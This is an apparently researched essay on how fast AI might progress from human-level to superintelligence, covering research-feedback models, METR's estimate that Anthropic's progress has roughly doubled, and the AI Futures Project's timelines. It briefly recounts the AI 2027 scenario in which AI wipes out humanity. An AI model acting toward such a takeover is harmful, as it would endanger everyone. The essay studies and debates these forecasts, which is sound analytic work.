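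On their figures, making software ten times more efficient adds about 15 points to the index, roughly what the best models have gained each year. For progress to sustain itself without more staff or chips, those 15 points would have to make research about ten times more productive, or roughly 15% per point, compounded. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 raised its research productivity by about 15%.

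Actual gains appear to have been smaller. In spring 2026, Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI had made them four times as productive. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above a model from February 2025, when AI had little clear effect on engineers' productivity, so a fourfold gain works out to about 9% per point. Cunningham and his co-authors think even that is probably too high. In September 2026, they concluded that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though it was getting stronger.

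That conclusion is less secure than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests. The 9% is an average, so gains could have been 5% a point over the first twelve points and 22% over the last four, which would put the most recent models above the threshold already. The threshold also depends on r. If r is 2.1, the highest value in the table above, the threshold falls to about 7%, which is below the estimated gains.

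### What the estimates imply for the length of a take-off

To turn this into years, we need to know how much progress lies between human-level AI and superintelligence. In comparing their model with *AI 2027*, Davidson and Houlden suggest that about six years of progress at the recent pace separate an AI that can automate AI research from one that is superhuman at it. If superintelligence in every other cognitive field takes another four years of progress, the total is ten. By this rough conversion, the take-off would last about ten years with no acceleration and a little over three at three times the recent pace.

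Davidson and Houlden think there is about a 60% chance that better software alone will produce more than three years of AI progress in a single year. They put the chance of more than ten years of progress in one year, which would be a complete take-off by this conversion, at about 20%. They think thirty years of progress in one year would require a radically new approach to AI.

Much of their result comes from assuming that software progress becomes 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8, as soon as AI takes over the research. At the recent pace, software doubles every three months, so at eight times that pace it would double every 11 days. Even if progress never sped up further, software would double 32 times in a year. That equals eight years of recent software progress, or about four years of overall AI progress, since they attribute only half of recent progress to software.

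By contrast, r speeds up progress only gradually in their median case. They use a β of about 0.25, partly because research needs computing power as well as labour. With that value, each doubling takes only about 3% less time than the one before. Someone who doubts the eightfold jump should therefore expect a longer take-off, even if r is above 1.

Epoch AI has also published more sceptical views. In 2025, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubted that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would raise efficiency more than tenfold. That is equivalent to about a year of recent progress, so most of the progress needed to reach superintelligence would have to come from something else.

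### Experiments need computing power

The main objection to a fast take-off is that AI researchers cannot make progress just by thinking. They have to test their ideas, which uses a lot of computing power, and a company cannot copy chips as easily as it can copy software.

How much this matters depends on whether extra researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments. They might design smaller tests, choose more promising ones, or find mistakes before running them. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. A high σ means that one input can easily replace another, and a σ near zero means that each is nearly useless without more of the other. A common formula for research that depends equally on labour L and computing power C is

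R = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

When σ is exactly 1, this becomes R = √(L × C). The table shows what happens to research when labour increases and computing power stays fixed:

| Increase in labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 2.7 times | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
| 100 times | 2.0 times | 5.3 times | 10 times | 30 times |
| 10,000 times | 2.0 times | 11 times | 100 times | 2,550 times |
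| Unlimited | 2 times | 16 times | unlimited | unlimited |

If σ is 0.5, a company with infinitely many AI researchers could only double its research. Davidson and Houlden assume that σ is 1, which is one reason they expect a large initial jump.

The evidence on σ conflicts. In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate it from how leading AI companies had changed their mix of staff and chips as prices changed. In their baseline calculation labour could easily replace computing power, but it could hardly do so at all once they allowed for the growing size of experiments on the most advanced models. Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote Cunningham's paper, which calls these earlier results inconclusive.

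Spending figures also do not show how much slower researchers would be with less computing power. One estimate in that paper is that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work that did not directly produce a released model. This shows that researchers use all the computing power they can get, but a company that could not hire enough good researchers would also buy them plenty of chips.

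Interviews suggest that researchers could adapt to limited computing power. Researchers interviewed for *AI 2027* thought that a tenfold cut in computing power would slow them by only 40%. In another survey, five researchers estimated how much faster progress would be if each person's work were done by 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Their answers ranged from 2 to 20 times. Even the lowest estimate would noticeably shorten a take-off, but the sample is tiny, and none of the five has experience with a 900-fold increase in labour.

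Better evidence may be coming from AI companies. METR found that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what that would mean if AI caused the change. Better software is only one source of progress, so software would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double in speed. If labour and experiments matter equally and σ is 1, labour would have to increase by the square of that, about four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten times because the faster pace has already used up some of the easier ideas.

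If AI labour really has more than doubled the pace of software progress, σ must be above 0.5 in the simple formula. It could still be 0.8, in which case a tenfold increase in labour could have a large effect now and a much smaller one later. Cotra notes that simply extrapolating a compounding speed-up would give superintelligence within a year, by late 2027. That extrapolation assumes the gains from extra labour will not tail off, and we cannot tell from the early part of the curve whether they will.

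A shortage of computing power could also limit training. Some better algorithms bring large gains only in very large models, so a company whose supply of chips had stopped growing might find methods it could not use. In the extreme case, better algorithms help only up to a limit set by the company's computing power, and further improvements do nothing until it gets more. But Cunningham and his co-authors suggest that researchers may have found so many methods for large models because they expected computing power to keep growing, and that they would look for different methods if the supply were fixed.

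The best experiment would randomly assign research teams different amounts of labour and computing power and compare their results. Cunningham and his co-authors suggest a cheaper version that uses AI labour, or asking managers what they could do with twice the staff or twice the chips. Until companies share such results, a σ somewhat below 1 seems a reasonable guess. That would limit how far an explosion could go on fixed hardware, but it could still allow several years' worth of progress in a single year.

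### Too many researchers

Extra researchers may also be less useful than the growth model assumes because some work has to be done in sequence. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

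In standard models, each extra researcher may contribute less than the last, but enough researchers can still produce any rate of progress. Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, adds a limit to that rate, which depends on how well people or machines can divide up research, coordinate it and combine the results. Training runs also contain long chains of calculations in which each step needs the result of the one before. More chips allow more runs at once but do not shorten any of them.

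In Trammell's model, an r above 1 therefore no longer guarantees an explosion. The explosion happens at full speed if methods of coordination improve at least as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, and more slowly if they improve less quickly than that but still faster than technology as a whole. If coordination improves only fast enough to support steady growth, automating research may speed up progress without making it keep accelerating.

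AIs doing research should be easier to coordinate than human researchers. New copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and records without months of training. But identical copies may make the same mistakes, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

His argument applies mainly to the number of researchers. AI systems that think faster, or choose better experiments, can speed up research without adding researchers. Forethought's model already treats speed and numbers differently. In one calculation, having 30 times as many researchers makes progress 2.8 times as fast, while having each researcher think 30 times as fast makes it 5.5 times as fast. Nobody has yet measured Trammell's ceiling for AI research. He proposes giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same problem for a fixed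 period, to see when extra agents stop helping.

### Better at AI research, but at what else?

The growth model measures AI by its ability to improve AI, which is only one of the tasks a superintelligence must excel at. Cunningham and his co-authors think that, in the near term, progress is more likely to accelerate in a few fields than across the board. The acceleration would mostly affect programming, mathematics and other work that a computer can check quickly.

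Even AI research contains tasks of both kinds. Suppose a training run has two stages that cost the same, and AI finds ways to make only one cheaper. Cutting that stage's cost to nothing would halve the total cost, and progress would then stop until someone improved the other stage. Cunningham and his co-authors call such a burst of progress a growth spurt. To people living through it, a growth spurt could look just like the start of an intelligence explosion.

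Fields other than AI research may depend on data that a data centre cannot produce. An AI could become much better at designing AI systems without learning how patients respond to a new drug or why a peace negotiation failed. It might invent a way to learn from far fewer examples, which would help it in every field. If it did not, superhuman AI research could arrive years before superintelligence, and the take-off would be longer than the software models imply.

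### Getting there without automated AI research

Superintelligence could also come from reinvesting AI revenue, even if AI doesn't improve itself. If AI earns enough money, companies can buy more chips, train better models on them and earn still more. Cunningham and his co-authors show that this loop can sustain an acceleration without better algorithms, provided each step is strong enough.

The computing power behind notable models has grown four to five times a year since 2010. On their figures, that growth alone adds nine or ten ECI points a year. Without any improvement in software, ten years' worth of progress at the recent pace would then take about 15 years. However, computing power would have to grow several billion times over that period, and the economy could not pay for that unless AI had already made it much larger. There is little sign yet of AI having that effect. In a survey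 they cite of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

Human researchers could also continue to improve AI, but this would be slow without more people or chips. Suppose research input had been tripling every year and then stayed constant, with λ and β both equal to 1. Over the next 20 years, software would become only about 23 times better, compared with more than three billion times better if input had kept tripling. A new idea could break this pattern, but nobody can extrapolate from an idea no one has had yet, so this route adds uncertainty in both directions.

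The quickest route may be to run many copies of a human-level AI at high speed. A company that replaced each of its 1,000 researchers with 30 copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, would have the equivalent of 900,000 researchers. If they could divide the work perfectly, a project that takes 1,000 people ten years would take them about four days. If each step depended on the last, ten years of thinking would take four months, plus the time for any experiments.

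Whether a well-coordinated group of copies of a human-level AI counts as superintelligence depends on the definition. Genewein and his co-authors use the standard of outperforming a large organisation, which such a group might meet almost as soon as human-level AI existed. It would not meet the AI Futures Project's standard, which compares a system with the best individual at each task.

### Does the length of the take-off matter for 2070?

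The table shows the chance of superintelligence by the end of 2070 if human-level AI is equally likely to arrive at the start of any year in a given decade:

| Human-level AI arrives in | Take-off of 1 year | Take-off of 10 years | Take-off of 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030s | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2040s | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| 2050s | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 2060s | 100% | 20% | 0% |

Most of the dispute about r therefore matters little to people who expect human-level AI by 2040, because today's young workers would still be working when the take-off ended, whether it lasted six months or 20 years. The dispute matters far more to someone who expects human-level AI in the 2060s, when a take-off of ten years instead of one would cut the chance of superintelligence arriving before those workers retire from 100% to 20%.

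The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 thought a take-off of thirty years or more was quite possible, while Metaculus users gave a median of 28 months. The estimates in this section are closer to the Metaculus figure. If progress simply continued at its recent pace, take-off would last about ten years. It would last thirty only if AI made researchers little more productive and growth in computing power also slowed sharply, or if AI mastered some fields long after others. That could happen, but an r slightly below 1 would not be enough to cause it.

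The length of the take-off also depends on the starting point. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) includes physical work, so AI might automate AI research years before HLMI arrives, and much or all of the take-off could be over by then.

If human-level AI has not arrived by 2060, the most likely reason is that progress in AI is harder than it looks today, which would also make a long take-off more likely. But the computing power built up by then, which Kokotajlo emphasises, would make a long take-off less likely.

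## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI is probably already speeding up AI research at Anthropic, although the size of the effect is uncertain and most of the evidence is not public. METR spent eleven weeks inside the company and reported on 5 November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mainly because its staff use AI so heavily. Models of the take-off usually start when AI does all the research. If METR is right, AI can speed up progress well before then.

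### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

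In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic's models are probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. These tasks have a clear goal, and a computer or an AI model can mark the results. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

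METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the best score among Anthropic's models has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

This confidence interval allows for noise in the data but assumes that the method of analysis is right. Bot Mutiny reports that METR got figures ranging from 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration, to 2.9 when it used other methods. When it included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR offers two explanations for that lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case 1.9 exaggerates the change. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case 1.4 is a poorer guide to Anthropic.

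The baseline is also uncertain. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports METR's warning that the latest number may look large because Anthropic had understated its previous progress. METR also sees reasons to think that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow. If the company's normal pace were 25% faster than METR measured, the speed-up would fall from 1.9 to about 1.5. The estimate could also be too low, because some growth rates have risen further in recent months and AECI has sometimes understated the growth in AI's real-world effects.

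The 1.9 also depends on models that the public cannot use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Anthropic had earlier put the speed-up at 1.7 in the technical documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure is higher because it includes the newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Zvi thinks the unreleased models rule out the idea that Anthropic made one big jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise carried on at its old pace, though he writes that someone could reasonably argue this from the public models alone.

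A single jump and a lasting change of pace can look the same after one year and still lead to very different forecasts. Here are three invented versions of the index, with the points gained in each year:

| | Year to October 2025 | Year to October 2026 | Year to October 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One jump, then the old pace | 10 | 19 | 10 |
| A lasting faster pace | 10 | 19 | 19 |
| A pace that rises by the same factor again | 10 | 19 | 36 |

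The unreleased models are evidence against a single jump, because scores kept climbing quickly after Mythos. But all three finished training within about four months, which is too short to show whether the pace has settled or is still rising.

### Why METR thinks AI is the main cause

METR guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the increase is 0.9 of the old pace, and 80% of that is about 0.7, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. If progress were only 1.3 times as fast overall, the same 80% share would mean that AI alone made it about 1.24 times as fast, which would be easy to miss without very good data.

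The guess comes partly from ruling out other causes. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not cause the acceleration. Scores tend to rise steadily when computing power grows by the same factor every year, so computing power would make them rise faster only if that factor increased. Anthropic uses much more computing power than it did two years ago, but it was already adding it quickly before October 2025.

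In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode about recursive self-improvement (RSI), Rodriguez argues that the acceleration has lasted too long for other explanations to work. A burst of hiring, a large new dataset or a research breakthrough might have started it, but none would have kept it going for a year. METR thinks causes other than AI probably did play a large part in late 2025, and that AI's share has grown since. Its interviews and surveys also suggested that using AI had roughly doubled the pace.

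Ruling out causes one at a time works only if the list of causes is complete. Several ordinary improvements in succession could keep progress fast for a year, even if no single one could. METR may have addressed this possibility, but outsiders cannot check because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure.

The finding went against what METR's staff had expected, which counts in METR's favour. A marked acceleration would be surprising, according to METR's summary (reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*), because research has diminishing returns and progress depends on growth in computing power. Most of the staff who worked on the assessment now think the pace has about doubled. Ryan Greenblatt, whose estimates of time-horizon growth appeared earlier, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according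 to Zvi.

### How much of the research does AI do?

Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their research more by assisting them than by doing work entirely on its own. METR saw some signs that this will soon change. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, understood METR to conclude that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints his reply in full.

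Anthropic's own measure, the R&D Automation Index, shows a similar result. It sorts the company's AI research and development into six levels, from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works fully autonomously. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person oversees it. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the share of work at this level rose from below 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but it had not reached AL5 in any area.

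These percentages don't translate directly into a speed-up. If people spent no time on the 26% of work that AI leads, and the other 74% took as long as before, the overall pace would be only about 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, AI would also have to make people much faster at the work they share with it. Anthropic also acknowledges the problem of using AI systems to evaluate work that AI has done.

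OpenAI has published success rates on individual tasks, but no measure of how fast its research is moving overall. Its "automated research intern" still failed more than half of the tasks that take a person two to four hours. The Indian Express reports that the company says it is "making strong progress" towards a much more capable AI researcher by March 2028. METR's assessment covers only Anthropic, so OpenAI's research may be speeding up by more or less than Anthropic's.

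### Twelve times as productive?

Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model reported being, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That was double the gain staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considers these reports very weak evidence. They came mostly from informal Slack polls that people answered with little effort. According to Infobae, METR also points out that one person's gain is not the same as a gain for the whole company.

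A twelvefold gain would also be very hard to achieve. If AI did part of a person's job instantly and left the rest unchanged, it would have to do eleven-twelfths of the job, or about 92%, to make that person 12 times as productive. Some staff may have meant only that they produce much more, including many programs and charts they would never have made by hand, which help the research only a little.

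In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported increase in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR asked. METR saw tentative reasons to think even these answers were too high. In the same month, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its sample size, framing and lack of detailed questions.

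Counting code avoids relying on people's opinions, but more code doesn't necessarily mean more work done. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, and says that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that coding agents alone must still have more than doubled what Anthropic's researchers achieve. He assumes that the code is as good and as concise as before. If AI uses four lines where a person would have used one, eight times as much code is only twice as much programming. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

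Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a stricter test for an earlier claim of a fourfold productivity gain. The gain would be fourfold if Anthropic would be equally happy with its current AI tools or with no AI and technical employees who worked four times as fast. According to the essay, it is very unlikely that Anthropic's models were that useful.

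Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, says the staff reports of a twelvefold gain fit surprisingly well with her own estimate of a tenfold increase in labour. Her estimate means that a researcher does ten days of thinking, reading and typing in one, which is worth more than having ten researchers.

The match is weak support, because the staff reports are poor evidence and her own figure depends heavily on assuming that labour and experiments matter equally. Under that assumption, making software improve 2.5 times as fast as before would take about 6 times as much labour, even before her adjustment for easier ideas running out. If labour counted for 70% of research and experiments for 30%, it would take about 3.7 times as much. So progress could have doubled even if AI has made staff far less than 12 times as productive.

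### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what kinds of evidence were missing. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's are very unsure how to fit it together. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement far more than METR thinks ideal. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, complains that the public received METR's conclusions without the evidence behind them.

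McCandlish replied that he shared many of METR's conclusions, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drives the speed-up would expose commercial secrets and show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where the company stands under its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling more powerful models.

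According to Cotra, one of those rules sets a threshold that Anthropic reaches when it sees or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring AI development inside the company more closely.

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. Brinsa describes a private version that was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgement that the public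 report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

Describing 1.97 as "less than two" gave the public a misleading impression of how close the company was to its own threshold, since a difference of 0.03 is meaningless when the uncertainty runs from 1.3 to 3. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Cotra believes Anthropic has crossed it by now. In the filing for its stock market launch, the company says only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

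Anthropic has conflicting incentives, because rapid progress may impress the investors it hopes to attract, but admitting that it had crossed the threshold would bring new obligations. METR depends on donations for funding and on AI companies for access, and experts quoted in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* worry about companies choosing their own reviewers. Still, METR publicly contradicted part of Anthropic's August report, which a compliant reviewer would probably not have done.

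More evidence may come from a separate arrangement that Anthropic announced on 15 October. Six METR employees now have office space, company hardware and access to internal systems. CNA reports that Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public. If the six measure the pace again in a year, they should be able to tell whether it has fallen back, stayed the same or kept rising.

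### From a doubled pace to a date

METR looked for obstacles in algorithms, data, and computing power for training and experiments, and found no significant ones that would block further progress over the next 12 months. It therefore sees a substantial risk that progress will speed up further. But it has little confidence in its finding about obstacles, because its view of them changed several times as more detailed information came in. Zvi notes that Anthropic also redacted the analysis behind that finding.

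Cotra's naive extrapolation gets from there to superintelligence within a year, which requires the speed-up to compound. Suppose research runs at twice the old pace, so the next year's worth of progress takes six months. If each year's worth of progress doubles the pace again, the following one takes three months, the one after that takes six weeks, and even an endless series would be over within 12 months. The result depends on how much each step speeds up the next. If the first year's worth still took six months but each later one took only a fifth less time than the one before, ten years' worth would take about 27 months.

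Cotra's own reasoning gives grounds to doubt the naive extrapolation. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so AI's contribution must keep growing just to hold the doubled pace. If AI made researchers ten times as fast this year and still only ten times as fast in 2028, progress would gradually slow again. The extrapolation therefore holds only if AI's help with research grows enough with each new model to outweigh the growing difficulty. The polls at Anthropic suggest that something like this is happening, but METR trusts that evidence least.

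Zvi found the doubling unsurprising and changed his views only slightly, because he already expected AI to speed up research. He agrees that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and thinks the outcome would probably be disastrous. But he does not treat that date as settled, because the estimates could be wrong, research could run into bottlenecks, the effects could be smaller than expected, or companies could stop. A date in 2027 requires that none of these happen.

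Sceptics can accept the measurement but reject the extrapolation. AECI covers tasks that a computer or a model can mark, and Naam argues that AI is improving more slowly at real work. METR itself is less sure that the acceleration extends to broad, loosely defined tasks. If it does not, Anthropic could soon have AI that is superb at programming but little better than today's at choosing what to research, and the compounding would stall because people would still have to make those choices.

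The next table shows what each view of the pace implies. It starts in October 2026 and measures the distance to superintelligence in years of progress at the old pace. In the last column, the first year brings two years' worth of progress, and the amount doubles each year after that.

| Progress still needed | Back to the old pace | Stays at twice the old pace | Pace doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
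| 5 years' worth | 2031 | 2029 | 2028 |
| 10 years' worth | 2036 | 2031 | 2029 |
| 20 years' worth | 2046 | 2036 | 2030 |
| 40 years' worth | 2066 | 2046 | 2031 |
| 80 years' worth | 2106 | 2066 | 2032 |

The differences between the columns matter a lot to someone deciding what to study next year. They matter less to the retirement question, because even the old pace would bring 44 years' worth of progress by late 2070. If the pace doubled and stayed there, it would bring 88. METR's finding should therefore make the biggest difference to people who thought superintelligence was between 44 and 88 years away at the old pace.

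Many of those people may have a good reason not to change their minds. If they expect a long wait because they think AI lacks something benchmarks do not test, such as good judgement about what is worth discovering, faster progress on benchmarks does not show that AI is any closer to having it. The pace Anthropic has kept up for one year also may not last for 44.

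## How do the authors of AI 2027 model superintelligence, and why have their dates moved?

On 5 November 2026, METR reported that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. Five days later, the AI Futures Project announced that it now expected AI to be able to take over AI research in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo had expected this around the end of 2028 and Lifland around 2030. The group's model covers the path from today's coding tools to superintelligence. Its authors have recorded most of their changes of mind since 2018, so readers can see which came from new evidence and which from rethinking the model.

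### The scenario and its most likely year

The group became widely known for *AI 2027*, a scenario it published in April 2025. In it, the AI systems of a fictional company, OpenBrain, automate coding, then AI research, and become superintelligent before the end of 2027. In one ending, AI wipes out humanity around 2030. In the other, people keep control of AI, but fewer than a hundred technology bosses and American officials end up with most of the power, according to *Introducing AI 2027*, a post by one of the team on Astral Codex Ten. Lifland told AXRP that the group knew of no good scenario that tried to follow events from start to finish.

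The team chose 2027 because Kokotajlo thought it was the most likely single year. His median was 2028, and other members' medians were in the late 2020s or early 2030s. *Introducing AI 2027* suggests treating the story as an 80th-percentile scenario for speed, meaning events had about a one-in-five chance of moving at least that fast.

The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* mixed up the two kinds of number, as other articles did, when it reported that the group had revised its date for superintelligence from 2027 to 2034. The 2034 date came from the group's December 2025 model with Lifland's parameters, which its website then displayed by default. 一色 (2026), in the Japanese trade-press article *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る*, gives the displayed dates as May 2031 for full coding automation and July 2034 for superintelligence.

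A fair comparison of forecasts uses the same person, milestone and statistic. The AI Futures Project's most consistent record is for Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI moved from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's moved from 2031 to January 2035. The delays were about two and a half and three and a half years, rather than seven. The project wrote to the newspapers about the errors, but only one replied, and it denied any error in its article.

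### titotal's critique of the first model

Alongside the scenario, the group published a model of when AI would become a "superhuman coder", meaning an AI that could match the output of a company's programmers if there were 30 times as many of them, each as good as the company's best and working 30 times as fast. In mid-2025, titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, reviewed the model's code and concluded that its basic structure was hard to justify.

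The main dispute was about the shape of a curve. One version of the model started with an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. In many of its simulations, each doubling then took 10% less time than the one before. The doubling times form a series whose sum is finite:

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

After 45 months the time horizon is infinite, so the model has AI reaching any threshold by then. The table compares this curve with steady growth, leaving out any extra speed-up from AI's help with research:

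| Threshold for a superhuman coder | Doublings needed | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks of work | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1 million years | 33 | 148 months | 44 months |

Two of the original forecasters had used thresholds of about six weeks and ten years, but with this curve the difference hardly affected the forecast. Another critic cut the starting horizon from 15 minutes to an absurd 15 nanoseconds, and the model still gave a median of 2035. The forecast therefore depends mostly on the assumed curve.

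titotal also objected that the group had given no good reason for choosing 10%, and had treated both that number and the starting horizon as exactly known. One of its arguments for accelerating growth even pointed the wrong way. The group had noted that companies now release models sooner after training them. That makes recent models appear earlier than they otherwise would have, so it makes progress look faster than it was.

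Kokotajlo and Lifland accepted several of these points and paid titotal a $500 reward. They dropped the argument about release dates and admitted that a graph they had posted online did not show a typical run of the model. The revised version also allowed for uncertainty about the 10%. Its median dates for a superhuman coder were 2029 and 2030, but it still gave roughly a 25% to 40% chance of one by the end of 2027.

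They continued to defend accelerating growth, arguing that an AI able to do a 100-year task probably needs little extra skill to do a 1,000-year one, while going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks may require a lot. They also argued that there is no good data on important influences on AI progress, and that leaving these out would also be a guess. This is a fair reason to include accelerating growth as a possibility, but it doesn't justify picking one curve over many others that bend upwards. The authors conceded that their choice was fairly arbitrary.

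### Stage one: automating coding

The AI Futures Model, which replaced the original model in December 2025, runs many simulations with different parameter values. Its central quantity is effective compute, which combines the computing power used for training with improvements in algorithms. If algorithms become three times as efficient, the same chips provide three times the effective compute.

The first stage ends when AI reaches the level of an Automated Coder (AC), meaning that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AIs. This milestone is somewhat easier to reach than the superhuman coder. The original method extended the trend in METR's time horizons until they reached a length that might correspond to an AC. The model then adjusts the trend for slower growth in chips and staff, for AI's help with research, and for the possibility that each doubling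 of the time horizon may get easier.

Nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an AC. In December, Kokotajlo wondered whether a horizon of one month would be enough or whether it would have to be a hundred years. These thresholds are about ten doublings apart, or about three and a half years at one doubling every four months.

Partly for this reason, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two more methods in August. The one they trust most uses coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they extend the trend in uplift minus one. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus one was doubling every five months, and that an AC would need an uplift of 20:

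time to AC = 5 months × log₂[(20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)] = about 21 months

Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028. The same formula shows how much the date depends on today's uplift:

| Uplift in August 2026 | Where the estimate comes from | Date of AC |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of a METR study | spring 2030 |
| 1.2 | High end of the same study | spring 2029 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | May 2028 |
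| 4 | A survey of Anthropic staff in April | autumn 2027 |

METR thought its results were too low, because programmers who expected AI to be useful were less willing to take part. The Anthropic figure, like other staff reports, is probably too high. Even so, the whole range covers less than three years. The doubling time matters as much, since one of ten months would move Kokotajlo's date from May 2028 to early 2030.

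The other new method extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue, which has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecasters have to guess how much revenue a company with an AC would earn, and allow for growth that has little to do with better AI, such as growth from shifting more chips from research to serving customers.

### Stage two: automating research taste

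A company with an AC can write code almost without limit, but it still has to decide which experiments to run. The group calls this skill research taste, which also includes choosing research directions and learning from results. The second stage ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), whose taste matches the best human researcher's. By then, the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

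Taste in choosing experiments matters because experiments use scarce computing power. In August, Lifland estimated that an experiment chosen by a top researcher is worth about four times as much as one chosen by a median researcher. On that estimate, a company with enough computing power for 100 experiments a month would learn about as much from 100 chosen by a top researcher as from 400 chosen by a median one. Faster coding cannot provide the same gain once the chips are fully in use.

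The length of this stage depends on how good AI's research taste is when the AC arrives, how quickly that taste improves as effective compute grows, and how much the AC speeds up research. The AI Futures Project estimated how quickly taste would improve from how quickly AI had passed through the human range on other measures. Research taste could take longer, because a choice of research direction takes longer to judge than a chess move or an exam answer.

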